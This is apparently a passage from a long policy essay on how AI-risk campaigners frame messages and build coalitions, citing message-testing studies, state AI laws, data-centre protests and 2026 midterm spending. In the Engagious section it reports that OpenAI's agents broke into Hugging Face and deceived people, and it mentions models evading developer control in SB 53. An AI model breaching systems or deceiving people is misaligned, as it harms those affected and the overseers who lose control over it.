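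The versions of the conversation that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. Neither differs reliably from zero, but with so few versions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Supplying plenty of facts was the best of the eight strategies for improving people's opinion of a petition and the worst for getting them to sign it.

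Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. If most voters already say they favour a ban on superintelligence, campaigners may gain more by finding out what gets those voters to write a letter than by improving the argument for persuading everyone else.

The most effective message also depends on the action. Sinclair (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 ways of encouraging 7,624 people to act on climate change. Stressing the social relevance of the problem worked best for sharing articles and petitions, while getting people to think about the future worked best for actions such as donating, volunteering and driving less. A campaign that judged its messages by how often people shared them could therefore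 pick the wrong one for recruiting volunteers. The results for thinking about the future are also slight evidence against assuming that people act only on what is happening now.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

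Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. On average, each person saw each message about three times. A message's score rises when someone picks it as most compelling and falls when someone picks it as least compelling, so a message that people pick equally often as both scores near zero.

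Jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did very well, with little difference between them. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups of the public. It did somewhat better with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

MaxDiff is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all call important, but it can only rank them against each other. One theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had made people eager to act or none had moved anyone. Respondents also judged how compelling the messages were without having to sign anything or contact anyone.

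A message about one catastrophic risk, weapons of mass destruction, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised its score. Campaigners who fear loss of control might take some encouragement from this, but warning about terrorists with a new virus is different from explaining why a company might be unable to stop its own AI system.

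The wording of a single message can also lower a theme's average. In one message on mental health, someone described AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. That message did so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero, when it would otherwise have been zero. The test had only three messages on existential risk, so a better-written one might have done better, although theme mattered more than style across the whole test.

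Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with something unconnected to their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers took them from work on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

They advise campaigners to begin with jobs, children and relationships, and to use the resulting pressure to secure tests before release, independent audits, liability and transparency rules. They warn that a campaign could stall at a shallow measure, such as age restrictions on chatbots. But even the measures they hope for are not specific to catastrophe, so a campaign could follow their advice fully and never ask for a ban on superintelligence.

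### Social Change Lab's trial

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about different harms on 3,467 British adults and gave them a chance to act. Its director's proposal on the funding site Manifund was for an experiment that would measure both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act, according to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*. Jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

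The best argument scores exactly 100, so the lab probably set the top score at 100 and measured the others against it. The worst argument scored 14, so zero presumably stands for something else, perhaps no effect at all. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act, or that extinction is a seventh as important to them as the environment.

On that reading, the raw differences could be large or tiny. If the environmental argument made an extra 10% of people willing to act, the extinction argument made an extra 1.4% willing. If the environmental argument added only 2%, the extinction argument added about 0.3%, and the best and worst arguments were less than two percentage points apart. Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, in which the lab presents the trial, ranks the arguments but doesn't give the size of their effects, so campaigners can't tell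 how much they would gain by switching to the most effective one.

Group size is another reason for caution. If each person read one argument and the lab divided people evenly, about 315 people read each argument. When a quarter of people sign a petition, two groups of that size can differ by about seven percentage points by chance. The index may be more precise than a count of signatures, but the exact order in the middle of the list is less reliable than the gap between the top and the bottom.

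Jobs came first in the American study and well behind the environment in the British one. Both findings can be right, because Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental theme in the American study. Their focus groups suggest why fear of losing one's job may produce little action. Participants cared a great deal about job loss, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely saw job loss as a political matter.

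British opinion on AI also shows how much concern and action can differ. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults from December 2025, in which 32% were extremely concerned that AI could take control of nuclear weapons and 22% about higher energy or water bills. The comparison is rough, because bills are only one part of environmental harm, but people might have expected from these figures that the catastrophe message would beat the environmental one in the lab's trial. However, Stone also found that people thought AI control of nuclear weapons was unlikely. That risk also gives a worried person nothing obvious to do, whereas a data centre needs planning permission from a council whose meetings she can attend.

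Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, reports an online experiment in which negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. A person can want more regulation and lower subsidies without having an opinion on whether anyone should build superintelligence, so campaigners should not assume that people who act on environmental concerns will accept the rest of an AI campaign's programme.

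### Anger and the people to blame

In Truthout's account of the trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab did not randomly assign people to feel angry, so those who were ready to act may already have been angrier. Still, the finding fits the accountability frame, which gives people someone to be angry with. Gideon Futerman's argument provides a culprit for extinction too, but a message that only describes the end of humanity leaves listeners afraid of a machine.

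Stone found something similar when he asked British voters about regulation. Reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only frame he tested that united voters for the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist Reform UK. Even most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. The frame may have such broad appeal because 68% of adults in his survey thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, while only 10% thought it would mainly benefit working people and the middle class.

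Stone also asked people to rate the persuasiveness of five policy messages from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages that offered hope without naming anyone did well while people listened but far worse once people had thought them over. They also divided people by party. Gentler pro-human advertising, which celebrates human hands and first dates, risks a similar problem, since viewers may enjoy it but be unsure what they are supposed to oppose.

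The results for "keep humans in control" are less straightforward. In Stone's survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% did not trust the government to control AI. A British campaign for human control could therefore hardly avoid the question of who should have that control.

These results don't show that blaming billionaires builds support for a ban on superintelligence. A Reform voter who likes the idea of reining in billionaires might want higher taxes on them, payment for copyrighted work or British data centres under British owners. The tests asked voters which account of the problem they preferred, but didn't ask them to choose between a tax and a ban.

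### From present problems to a future catastrophe

Most of these tests compared present harms and catastrophe as competing messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, reports on tests of a message that combines them. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen, so researchers can see which sentences appeal to them and which put them off. Engagious ran two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

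The firm recommends a story in four parts:

1. AI is already causing trouble through job losses, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and the loss of privacy.
2. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and deceived people.
3. In future, people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI could become a threat by itself.
4. The companies are not taking safety seriously enough, so the government should step in with specific measures.

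The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to argue that AI posed future dangers. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the breach, which most listeners had never heard. Many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Listeners began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

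The breach may not explain the whole effect. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood, and it replaced the weaker claim that AI makes people dumber with a complaint about dehumanisation. Focus groups are small, and Engagious calls the effect sizable without publishing dial scores or the number of participants. The firm had expected listeners to need the opening about present harms before they would consider a catastrophe. But it reports no group that heard about Hugging Face without that opening, so mentioning the breach might have worked just as well alone.

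The measures in the fourth part are easier to sell than a ban. Engagious proposed that:

- the Department of Energy should test AI systems
- companies should report worrying incidents
- companies should have a kill switch
- the government should tighten export controls on AI chips
- states should be free to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- residents should have more say over data centres

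In July people supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a coalition could ask for every one of them without first settling the argument about extinction. But the tests show little about support for demands specific to catastrophe. The listeners who became frightened of a future catastrophe in August were not asked about a ban on superintelligence, and the measures they did hear about were already popular.

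Some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. Humans in Control also wants an agreement, so its volunteers might start by talking about China when they meet such men. The volunteers would still have to find out whether the men wanted to restrain every country, including America.

Engagious also gave its listeners a full case for the other side, which the Future of Life Institute's voters did not get. The listeners did not believe that case's promises about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Companies with large advertising budgets would presumably improve their script after such a result, as Engagious improved the one for safety.

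### Does one fear displace another?

In 2023 some Ethics researchers complained that talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

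This offers some reassurance to a union considering sharing a platform with people who fear extinction. Hearing about superintelligence will probably not make its members forget about automated firing. But the 2023 complaint was also about money and regulators' attention, and a survey of the public cannot show how a foundation or a ministry divides its time.

Absorption would work in the other direction, with talk about present harms displacing demands about catastrophe. The experiments do not test this, and the effects in the two directions may differ. A father who worries about his son's chatbot is reminded of it at home every evening, so an hour of discussion about superintelligence is unlikely to change his mind. Someone who began worrying about superintelligence last week has no such daily reminder, so an hour on chatbots might push that worry aside or persuade her that ordinary consumer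 protection will deal with AI in general. It might instead make her trust the speaker and listen more closely afterward, as Engagious hopes. Hoes and Gilardi's result is compatible with any of these outcomes.

People can also be concerned about AI without wanting a particular law. After hearing a broad campaign, a woman who had supported the ban might remain as frightened of extinction but decide that audits and a kill switch are enough. Researchers who measured only her concern would find no absorption, even though she had stopped supporting the ban.

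### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the three frames with each other and then measures, weeks later, what people are willing to do about catastrophic risk. *Messages, frames and messengers*, an essay by a communications specialist, reports finding no neutral organization that tests messages for everyone working on AI and shares the results for free, as the charity Climate Outreach does for climate change.

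Researchers could supply the missing evidence with a fairly ordinary experiment. They would divide a large sample of Americans at random into eight groups:

- Three groups would read about present harms, each through a different frame: human control, company accountability or being pro-human.
- Three more would read the same texts with an added passage on loss of control and the demand for a ban on superintelligence.
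- One would read only the added passage, with a warning of extinction.
- One would read something of the same length about an unrelated subject.

All three frames would have to use the same examples of present harm, in texts that are equally long and well written. Otherwise an accountability message about a dead teenager might beat a control message about loan applications because of the example rather than the frame.

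The most informative comparison would be between people who read about catastrophe alone and people who read about it after the present harms. If the second group supported the ban less, the present harms would have displaced concern about catastrophe, and if they supported it more, the broader story would have made them more receptive. Comparing the versions with and without catastrophe would show whether mentioning it reduces action on present harms, since a passage about extinction might put off parents who would otherwise have written to their representative about chatbots.

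Asking everyone whether they agree with a ban would mostly reproduce the 69% result from the institute's poll. A harder question would mention a drawback, such as slower progress in medicine. Another would be which of five demands the campaign should keep if lawmakers will accept only one. People would then have to choose between the ban and demands such as age checks for chatbots, as they would in a negotiation.

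Three or four weeks later, the researchers would contact everyone again, repeat the questions and offer them real actions to take. Participants could write to their representative about the ban, chatbots or data centres. They could also divide a payment between groups that campaign on each issue, much as Hackenburg and colleagues let their participants donate. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes another useful measure, in which people could proofread sets of numbers in exchange for donations. Few people will do much of this work only to look good, because it is dull.

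The experiment would have to be large because few people take costly action. Suppose 10% of those who read only about catastrophe later write in support of the ban, and 13% of those who read about it through the accountability frame. If *p* and *q* are these two shares, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. This comes to about 1,800 people in each group, or a little over 14,000 altogether. If 30% don't answer the second time, the researchers must start with about 20,000. That is more than the 14,779 people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but not beyond a well-funded organisation.

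Such a study would still cover only individuals, and a coalition also has to recruit organisations. Researchers could test that in the field by sending differently framed invitations to randomly chosen union branches and congregations. They could then count how many invited a speaker, how many gave money and how many were still asking for the ban a year later. In a loosely similar study described by the LSE, a London university, researchers varied the pictures and tone of adverts for a talk by the climate group Extinction Rebellion to find out how to move people from passive concern to collective action.

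## Does catastrophic risk drop out when a broad coalition presses for laws?

Even a good experiment on messages would not show what happens in a legislature, where a coalition can lose a demand that all its members still support. In the clearest cases where a demand about catastrophe failed, a governor removed or vetoed it, and the other members of the coalition were not to blame. But American politics gives some reason to worry to those who fear a catastrophe and think their demand is bound to be lost. They expect lawmakers to give something to unions, parents and the neighbours of data centres, and nothing to the group worried about extinction.

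### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the researcher and writer Anton Leicht advises people who work on AI safety against building a popular movement. Most people who want AI regulated, he notes, are not thinking about loss of control. He argues that a movement big enough to impress politicians would therefore have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. These people would bring their own demands, and Leicht doubts that safety campaigners could keep them focused on safety demands instead.

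One difficulty is that nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, and the best guess changes with the technology. Leicht thinks that if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit on training runs above 10²⁵ calculations, its demand would by now be unworkable. Experts can quietly drop an outdated proposal, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Lawmakers are not much quicker to update their proposals. For example, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar used the 10²⁵ limit in their superintelligence bill of September 2026.

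Campaigners against extinction also can't show progress, because nobody can observe the risk falling. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show their supporters that each step helped. Leicht expects members to turn instead to goals where they can see progress, and leaders with nothing better to offer will follow them.

He also worries that protest could discredit the experts who already advise officials. Few people outside the field can tell a research institute from a protest group with the same donors, so a foolish slogan from one will count against both. Radical protesters can help moderates mainly when the public sees the two as separate. Once safety donors pay for a movement, opponents can dismiss genuine public anger as bought by the donors. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already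 ignoring advice they could trace to the field's main funders.

Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* applies the argument to a moratorium on new data centres that Sanders had introduced the week before. When the coalition bargains over details, he writes, the people who fear a catastrophe will have the smallest lobby. They might get a pause but lose the ban on chip exports, or get checks on products but no limits on what companies do internally. Politicians who want an achievement before the presidential primaries will not wait years for a treaty. Leicht thinks half of this package is worse than nothing, because a pause in the United States alone would move the work to countries where American voters have no say. In the ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, however, he allows that a coordinated slowdown might work.

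### McCoy's reply

Alex McCoy, then at Humans First, called this attitude "anti-politics" when he spoke to Transformer. He argued that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape what it passes. If people who fear extinction are not among them, nobody in the negotiation has a reason to defend their demands. McCoy also thinks that good arguments alone will never match the industry's money, so the field needs allies with power of their own.

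He is surely right that staying away does harm, but his argument doesn't show that taking part is enough, since a group can help win a campaign without getting what it wanted. The possible allies are also some way from being a coalition. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among screenwriters striking over AI, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence.

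The two men differ most over whether good rules can be won without stirring up the public. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that experts can still reach precise compromises on the most powerful systems while few voters are paying attention, and that they should do so before that changes. One objection is that companies will spend money to block every rule if they have no angry voters to fear. Leicht calls this a rational reason to stir up the public, and he urges the industry to compromise before populists force worse laws on it. If the industry ignores him, his approach offers rather little to someone who thinks a catastrophe may be a few years away.

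Leicht concedes that broad coalitions are good at stopping things. Groups can oppose a bill for different reasons, but to write one together they have to agree on what it says.

### How a demand disappears

A coalition can gradually lose a catastrophe-specific demand without anyone deciding to drop it. This often begins with a shift in what its members blame. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), an essay on the security expert's blog Schneier on Security, urges organisers to reject the AI companies' talk of safety and to campaign against concentrated wealth and power, without "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence". The argument that both kinds of harm have a common cause lets organisers appeal to both anger at billionaires and fear of what they are building, but an organiser who follows this essay's advice would appeal only to the anger.

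Members then start to campaign for whatever would address the new complaint. Ekō's petition is already a step in that direction, since it links to a ban on superintelligence but doesn't ask for one. Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects and also worries about advanced AI, fears that voters will judge candidates in the same way. A candidate who wants to ban data centres may look tougher than one who wants to regulate the most powerful models. Once the legislature has passed one AI bill, a second can seem unnecessary.

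Lawmakers look for the easiest way to satisfy the people who call them. Suppose a senator gets 100 calls about AI, 60 about electricity bills, 30 about jobs and 10 about superintelligence. Making data centres pay for their own power lines would deal with most of the calls and annoy a few companies, while restricting the training of powerful models would deal with ten calls and turn the whole industry against her. Time (2026) reports growing demands from both parties, and from Trump, that technology companies pay their "fair share" of utility costs. Such a law would help households with high bills but would not stop any data centres.

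A coalition can go through the first of these changes without the others. Sanders blames billionaires for AI as readily as anyone in Congress, but he still introduced a ban on superintelligence.

### The fight over data centres

Opposition to data centres is the best place to look for a broader cause absorbing concern about catastrophe, because it is far larger than any campaign about extinction. By the spring of 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against projects, over twice as many as at the start of the year. These groups and other local opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These sums include projects that developers may still build later or elsewhere. In a Gallup poll in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near their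 community.

PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Signing a petition is easier than marching, but more than 1,800 people in one small Pennsylvania town signed one against a data centre and stopped the project.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats local fights over data centres as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. Yglesias (2026), in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, thinks the fights are about local effects. Masley agrees with Yglesias, citing a poll by the news site Heatmap that asked opponents to explain their reasons in their own words. Very few gave a reason related to AI safety. Some of them may fear advanced AI as well, since people tend to answer open questions with whatever comes to mind first, but an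 organiser can't assume that they do.

Masley thinks opponents of data centres do little to slow down dangerous AI, even unintentionally. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked data centres moved to another state. Companies do most of their advanced training at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Most refusals affect data centres that would run existing models for customers, so the public might get slower and more expensive chatbots while training went on as before. He makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be reasonable policy.

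Most politicians who propose moratoria are not thinking of superintelligence either. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* counts at least 12 state legislatures with such bills and calls Sanders one of the few people to justify a moratorium on grounds of AI safety. According to NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), the bill that the Maine House passed in April 2026 would halt large data centres until November 2027 and set up a council to review new proposals. The end date does not depend on whether AI has become safer.

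### Does Sanders's moratorium depend on safety?

In February 2026 Sanders argued for a national moratorium in CounterPunch's *We Need a Federal Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026). He said the local officials who had stopped construction were right about land, water and electricity costs. The same month, according to Transformer, he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their institute in Berkeley. The two had written a book warning of extinction. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* (2026) quotes him calling fears that people could lose control over the planet "very serious".

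He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill in March. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), begins with warnings from AI's developers and critics. They include the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping us out, and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Under the bill nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress passed a law that expressly ended the moratorium. That law would have to:

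- make the government review and approve AI products before their release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public
- stop data centres from raising household bills or harming the environment
- let local people approve or reject each project
- require union labour and forbid public subsidies

So the moratorium depends partly on safety. The review is meant to stop products that threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". But the conditions do not mention superintelligence or loss of control, although the bill's opening does. A review before release would also have come too late to prevent the breach of Hugging Face.

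The conditions are also weaker than they look, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could lift the moratorium in return for union jobs and lower bills, without requiring the safety review. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as leverage for winning democratic control over AI. Using that leverage means agreeing to lift the moratorium in exchange for something, and the unions, the towns and the people who fear extinction would each want something different.

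A separate section of the bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risks from AI. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* points out that Leicht had expected a broad coalition to leave such a measure out. But sponsors can include everything they want when they introduce a bill, and Leicht, who knew about the export ban, was predicting what would survive the bargaining.

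Early reactions in the Senate support his view that moderates would not offer a milder version. He reports that the Democrats Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". He also expected moderates to borrow the talk about jobs and leave out catastrophe. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Ed Markey's office shows what that would look like, though Markey is hardly a moderate. Its six headings cover workers, children, biased AI, healthcare, data centres and sharing AI's wealth. The agenda alone isn't evidence of absorption, since nothing in it suggests that Markey ever considered a section on catastrophe.

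Sanders moved the other way. He began the year with concerns about land, water and electricity, and by September he was asking for a ban on superintelligence. People who fear extinction had reached him early and he took their warnings seriously, as McCoy's argument would predict. But he is only one senator, and Congress has passed neither of his bills.

Humans First is a less expected exception. It protests against data centres and recruits people who oppose them locally, but its *Big Tech is building in your backyard* rejects a national moratorium and calls the group pro-innovation. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that it also organised a letter from more than 60 people linked to Trump, including Steve Bannon, asking the White House to make companies submit their most powerful models for review before release. This demand is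 not specific to catastrophe, since national security is reason enough to want it, but it does concern powerful AI models rather than data centres.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a multi-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht gives much of the credit to public opposition that Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled. He says the opponents ranged from artists in Nashville to guests on Bannon's programme who feared extinction, and that PauseAI's part was tiny compared with Bannon's.

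They did not need a common frame. A singer could want her state to protect her voice from imitation, a parent could want rules for chatbots, and a state legislator could want to keep his powers. The vote included no demand specific to catastrophe, so none could drop out. The campaign was mostly about other issues, but people who feared extinction gained from it because the vote left states free to pass laws about catastrophic risk. California did so within three months.

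We cannot tell from the result which argument persuaded the senators. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, and others may also have just gone along with the majority.

### What survived in the states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the most powerful AI models, and lawmakers weakened the demands behind both. They also weakened a popular demand about children and chatbots.

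| Subject | Stronger demand that failed | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful models, California | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; the ability to shut models down (SB 1047, vetoed in 2024) | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers (SB 53, 2025) |
| Powerful models, New York | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm (in the bill the legislature passed in 2025) | Published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours (RAISE Act, signed in 2025 and then amended) |
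| Companion chatbots, California | No companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably cause certain harms (AB 1064, vetoed in 2025) | Notices that the user is talking to AI, reminders to take breaks, rules for suicidal users and a right to sue (SB 243, 2025) |

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his SB 1047. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 and argued for it mainly on grounds of transparency, a mild version of the accountability frame. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example because a model evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish their plans for managing such risks. They must also tell the state if they lose control of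 a model and someone is hurt, and summarise the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally.

These provisions deal specifically with catastrophe, and they did not need a mass movement to pass. This partly supports Leicht, who names Encode as the sort of narrow organisation he prefers to a movement. Encode speaks for young people, and Leicht praises its work against sexual images of children. But Encode had a committed ally in Senator Wiener, and the transparency rules cost the companies far less than SB 1047 would have.

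People with a present grievance did campaign for New York's RAISE Act, a law about catastrophe sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. The Verge reported in December 2025 that more than 150 parents had asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill without changes. The technology industry was also lobbying Hochul, who signed it that month on condition that it be amended. The amendments brought it close to California's law and removed the limit on releasing dangerous models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

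Campaigners in New York lost a demand specific to catastrophic risk, even though the parents had asked Hochul to keep the limit and had not replaced it with a demand for age checks on chatbots. McCoy could argue that the limit needed more allies like these parents, while Leicht could argue that it had such allies and they made no difference. Nobody can show whether the parents' letter affected the parts that survived.

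The same caution applies to Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on powerful models. A provision on catastrophic risk in its text would show that the demand had survived, but not which frame had won support for it. Legislators might want such a provision because they fear a catastrophe or because they distrust the companies, and a company might accept one because it already follows similar rules in California.

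A recognisable public campaign contributed much more to California's chatbot law, SB 243. Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death, supported the bill, and the arguments for it were about children throughout. The law contains nothing about catastrophe, but it did not displace SB 53 either. The legislature passed both in the same session, and Newsom signed them two weeks apart. Masley's fear that one AI law would make the next seem unnecessary did not come true in California, but it may be more justified in Congress, which passes far fewer laws and tends to put many subjects into one bill.

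Newsom's veto of AB 1064 also shows that legislators and governors prefer a weaker measure even when a stronger one is popular. The parents wanted dangerous AI companions kept away from children, but they got only warnings and reminders.

### Advertisements that left out frontier safety

The most troubling case for people who fear that a broad coalition will drop catastrophic risk involves a group on their own side. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. Leicht explains in *The Flood* that Congress would adopt a national version of the strongest state laws on powerful models, make them easier to enforce, and give more money to the federal centre that tests AI. In return, federal law would override many state laws on AI development.

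Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group linked to the political network Public First, rejected the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, the advertisements attacked the draft's effect on state laws and tied this to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht says they did not discuss whether the draft would make powerful AI safer.

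Leicht is not neutral, because he liked the draft, but his explanation is persuasive. The group had fought the 2025 moratorium alongside unions and child-safety campaigners, and most of those allies would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on powerful models. The group may also have opposed the draft for the sake of safety, expecting a better deal later. Even so, people who saw the advertisements learned nothing about catastrophic risk from them. Politicians thinking of offering a similar deal also saw that safety campaigners might run advertisements against them.

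The Future of Life Institute used similar arguments when the White House proposed to override state laws. In *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*, the institute's policy chief calls the plan a handout to technology companies at the expense of "our kids, our communities, and our jobs". The statement also says AI threatens to replace people wholesale, but does not mention extinction.

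In the November 2026 elections, Public First, whose funders include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter AI rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million on candidates who favour lighter rules. Of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress, 10 won. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and two of its races were still undecided.

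These figures are a poor guide to what voters think about AI, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that in races that money could have changed, most of the AI and cryptocurrency groups' spending backed candidates who lost. The AI groups also came to avoid close contests. The two biggest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis of official records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as reported in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

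They fought hardest over Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. One advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that sells to the immigration agency ICE, and did not mention his AI law.

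Any group can talk about present harms. In September Zac Moffatt, who helps to run Leading the Future, promised policies that "protect workers, families, and communities", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A campaign for strict regulation could have made the same promise. If groups on both sides promise to protect families, voters need to hear concrete demands to tell them apart.

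Candidates who talked about data centres did well. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used voters' unease about data centres to beat Republicans. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks the issue helped shape key races. Wiener and Manny Rutinel both won seats in Congress. Rutinel had written an AI law in Colorado and made it central to his campaign.

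None of this shows that an AI message decided the election, since Democrats were winning almost everywhere. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two subjects, so voters worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as those worried about superintelligence. After the vote, Casar said that the new majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". He had sponsored the House version of the superintelligence ban, but a colleague who agreed with his statement could act on it in many easier ways than supporting the ban.

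### "Doomers" and "Luddites"

Opponents have a label for each half of a broad coalition. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in The Dossier, claims in its full title that "AI doomsayers" built a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. It describes Humans First as a censorship project of the effective altruist left. The censorship charge is exaggerated, since the group asks for reviews of AI models and a say over data centres. But two staff members of the Center for AI Safety did set up Humans First, so the attack has some basis in fact. Leicht predicted this damage in 2025. A conservative mother who worries about chatbots may come to think that somebody else's donors planted the worry.

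The other label is "Luddite", for people who seem to dislike technology itself. Sanders wrote that when he first proposed a moratorium, people saw it as a "radical, fringe and Luddite idea". Leicht, who himself calls the moratorium's supporters Luddites, expects ambitious lawmakers to condemn the moratorium only to show that their own proposals are moderate. Humans First may call itself pro-innovation to avoid the label.

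When a campaign covers both extinction risk and data centres, its opponents can call the campaigners doomers in front of people who want help with their bills, and Luddites in front of people who like their new software. Nobody has shown that either label moved many votes in 2026. The labels may have more effect on the campaigners. A group that is afraid of being called doomers has a good reason to leave superintelligence out of its advertisements. If it does, it has dropped that demand before any ally or legislator asked it to.

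## Can groups campaign together and keep separate messages?

A group can also protect its demand by keeping its message separate from other groups'. Groups that disagree about what is wrong with AI can still march together or sign a joint demand without a master frame, while each explains the problem in its own way. Two British groups with very different worries about AI tried this in February 2026.

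### The march through King's Cross

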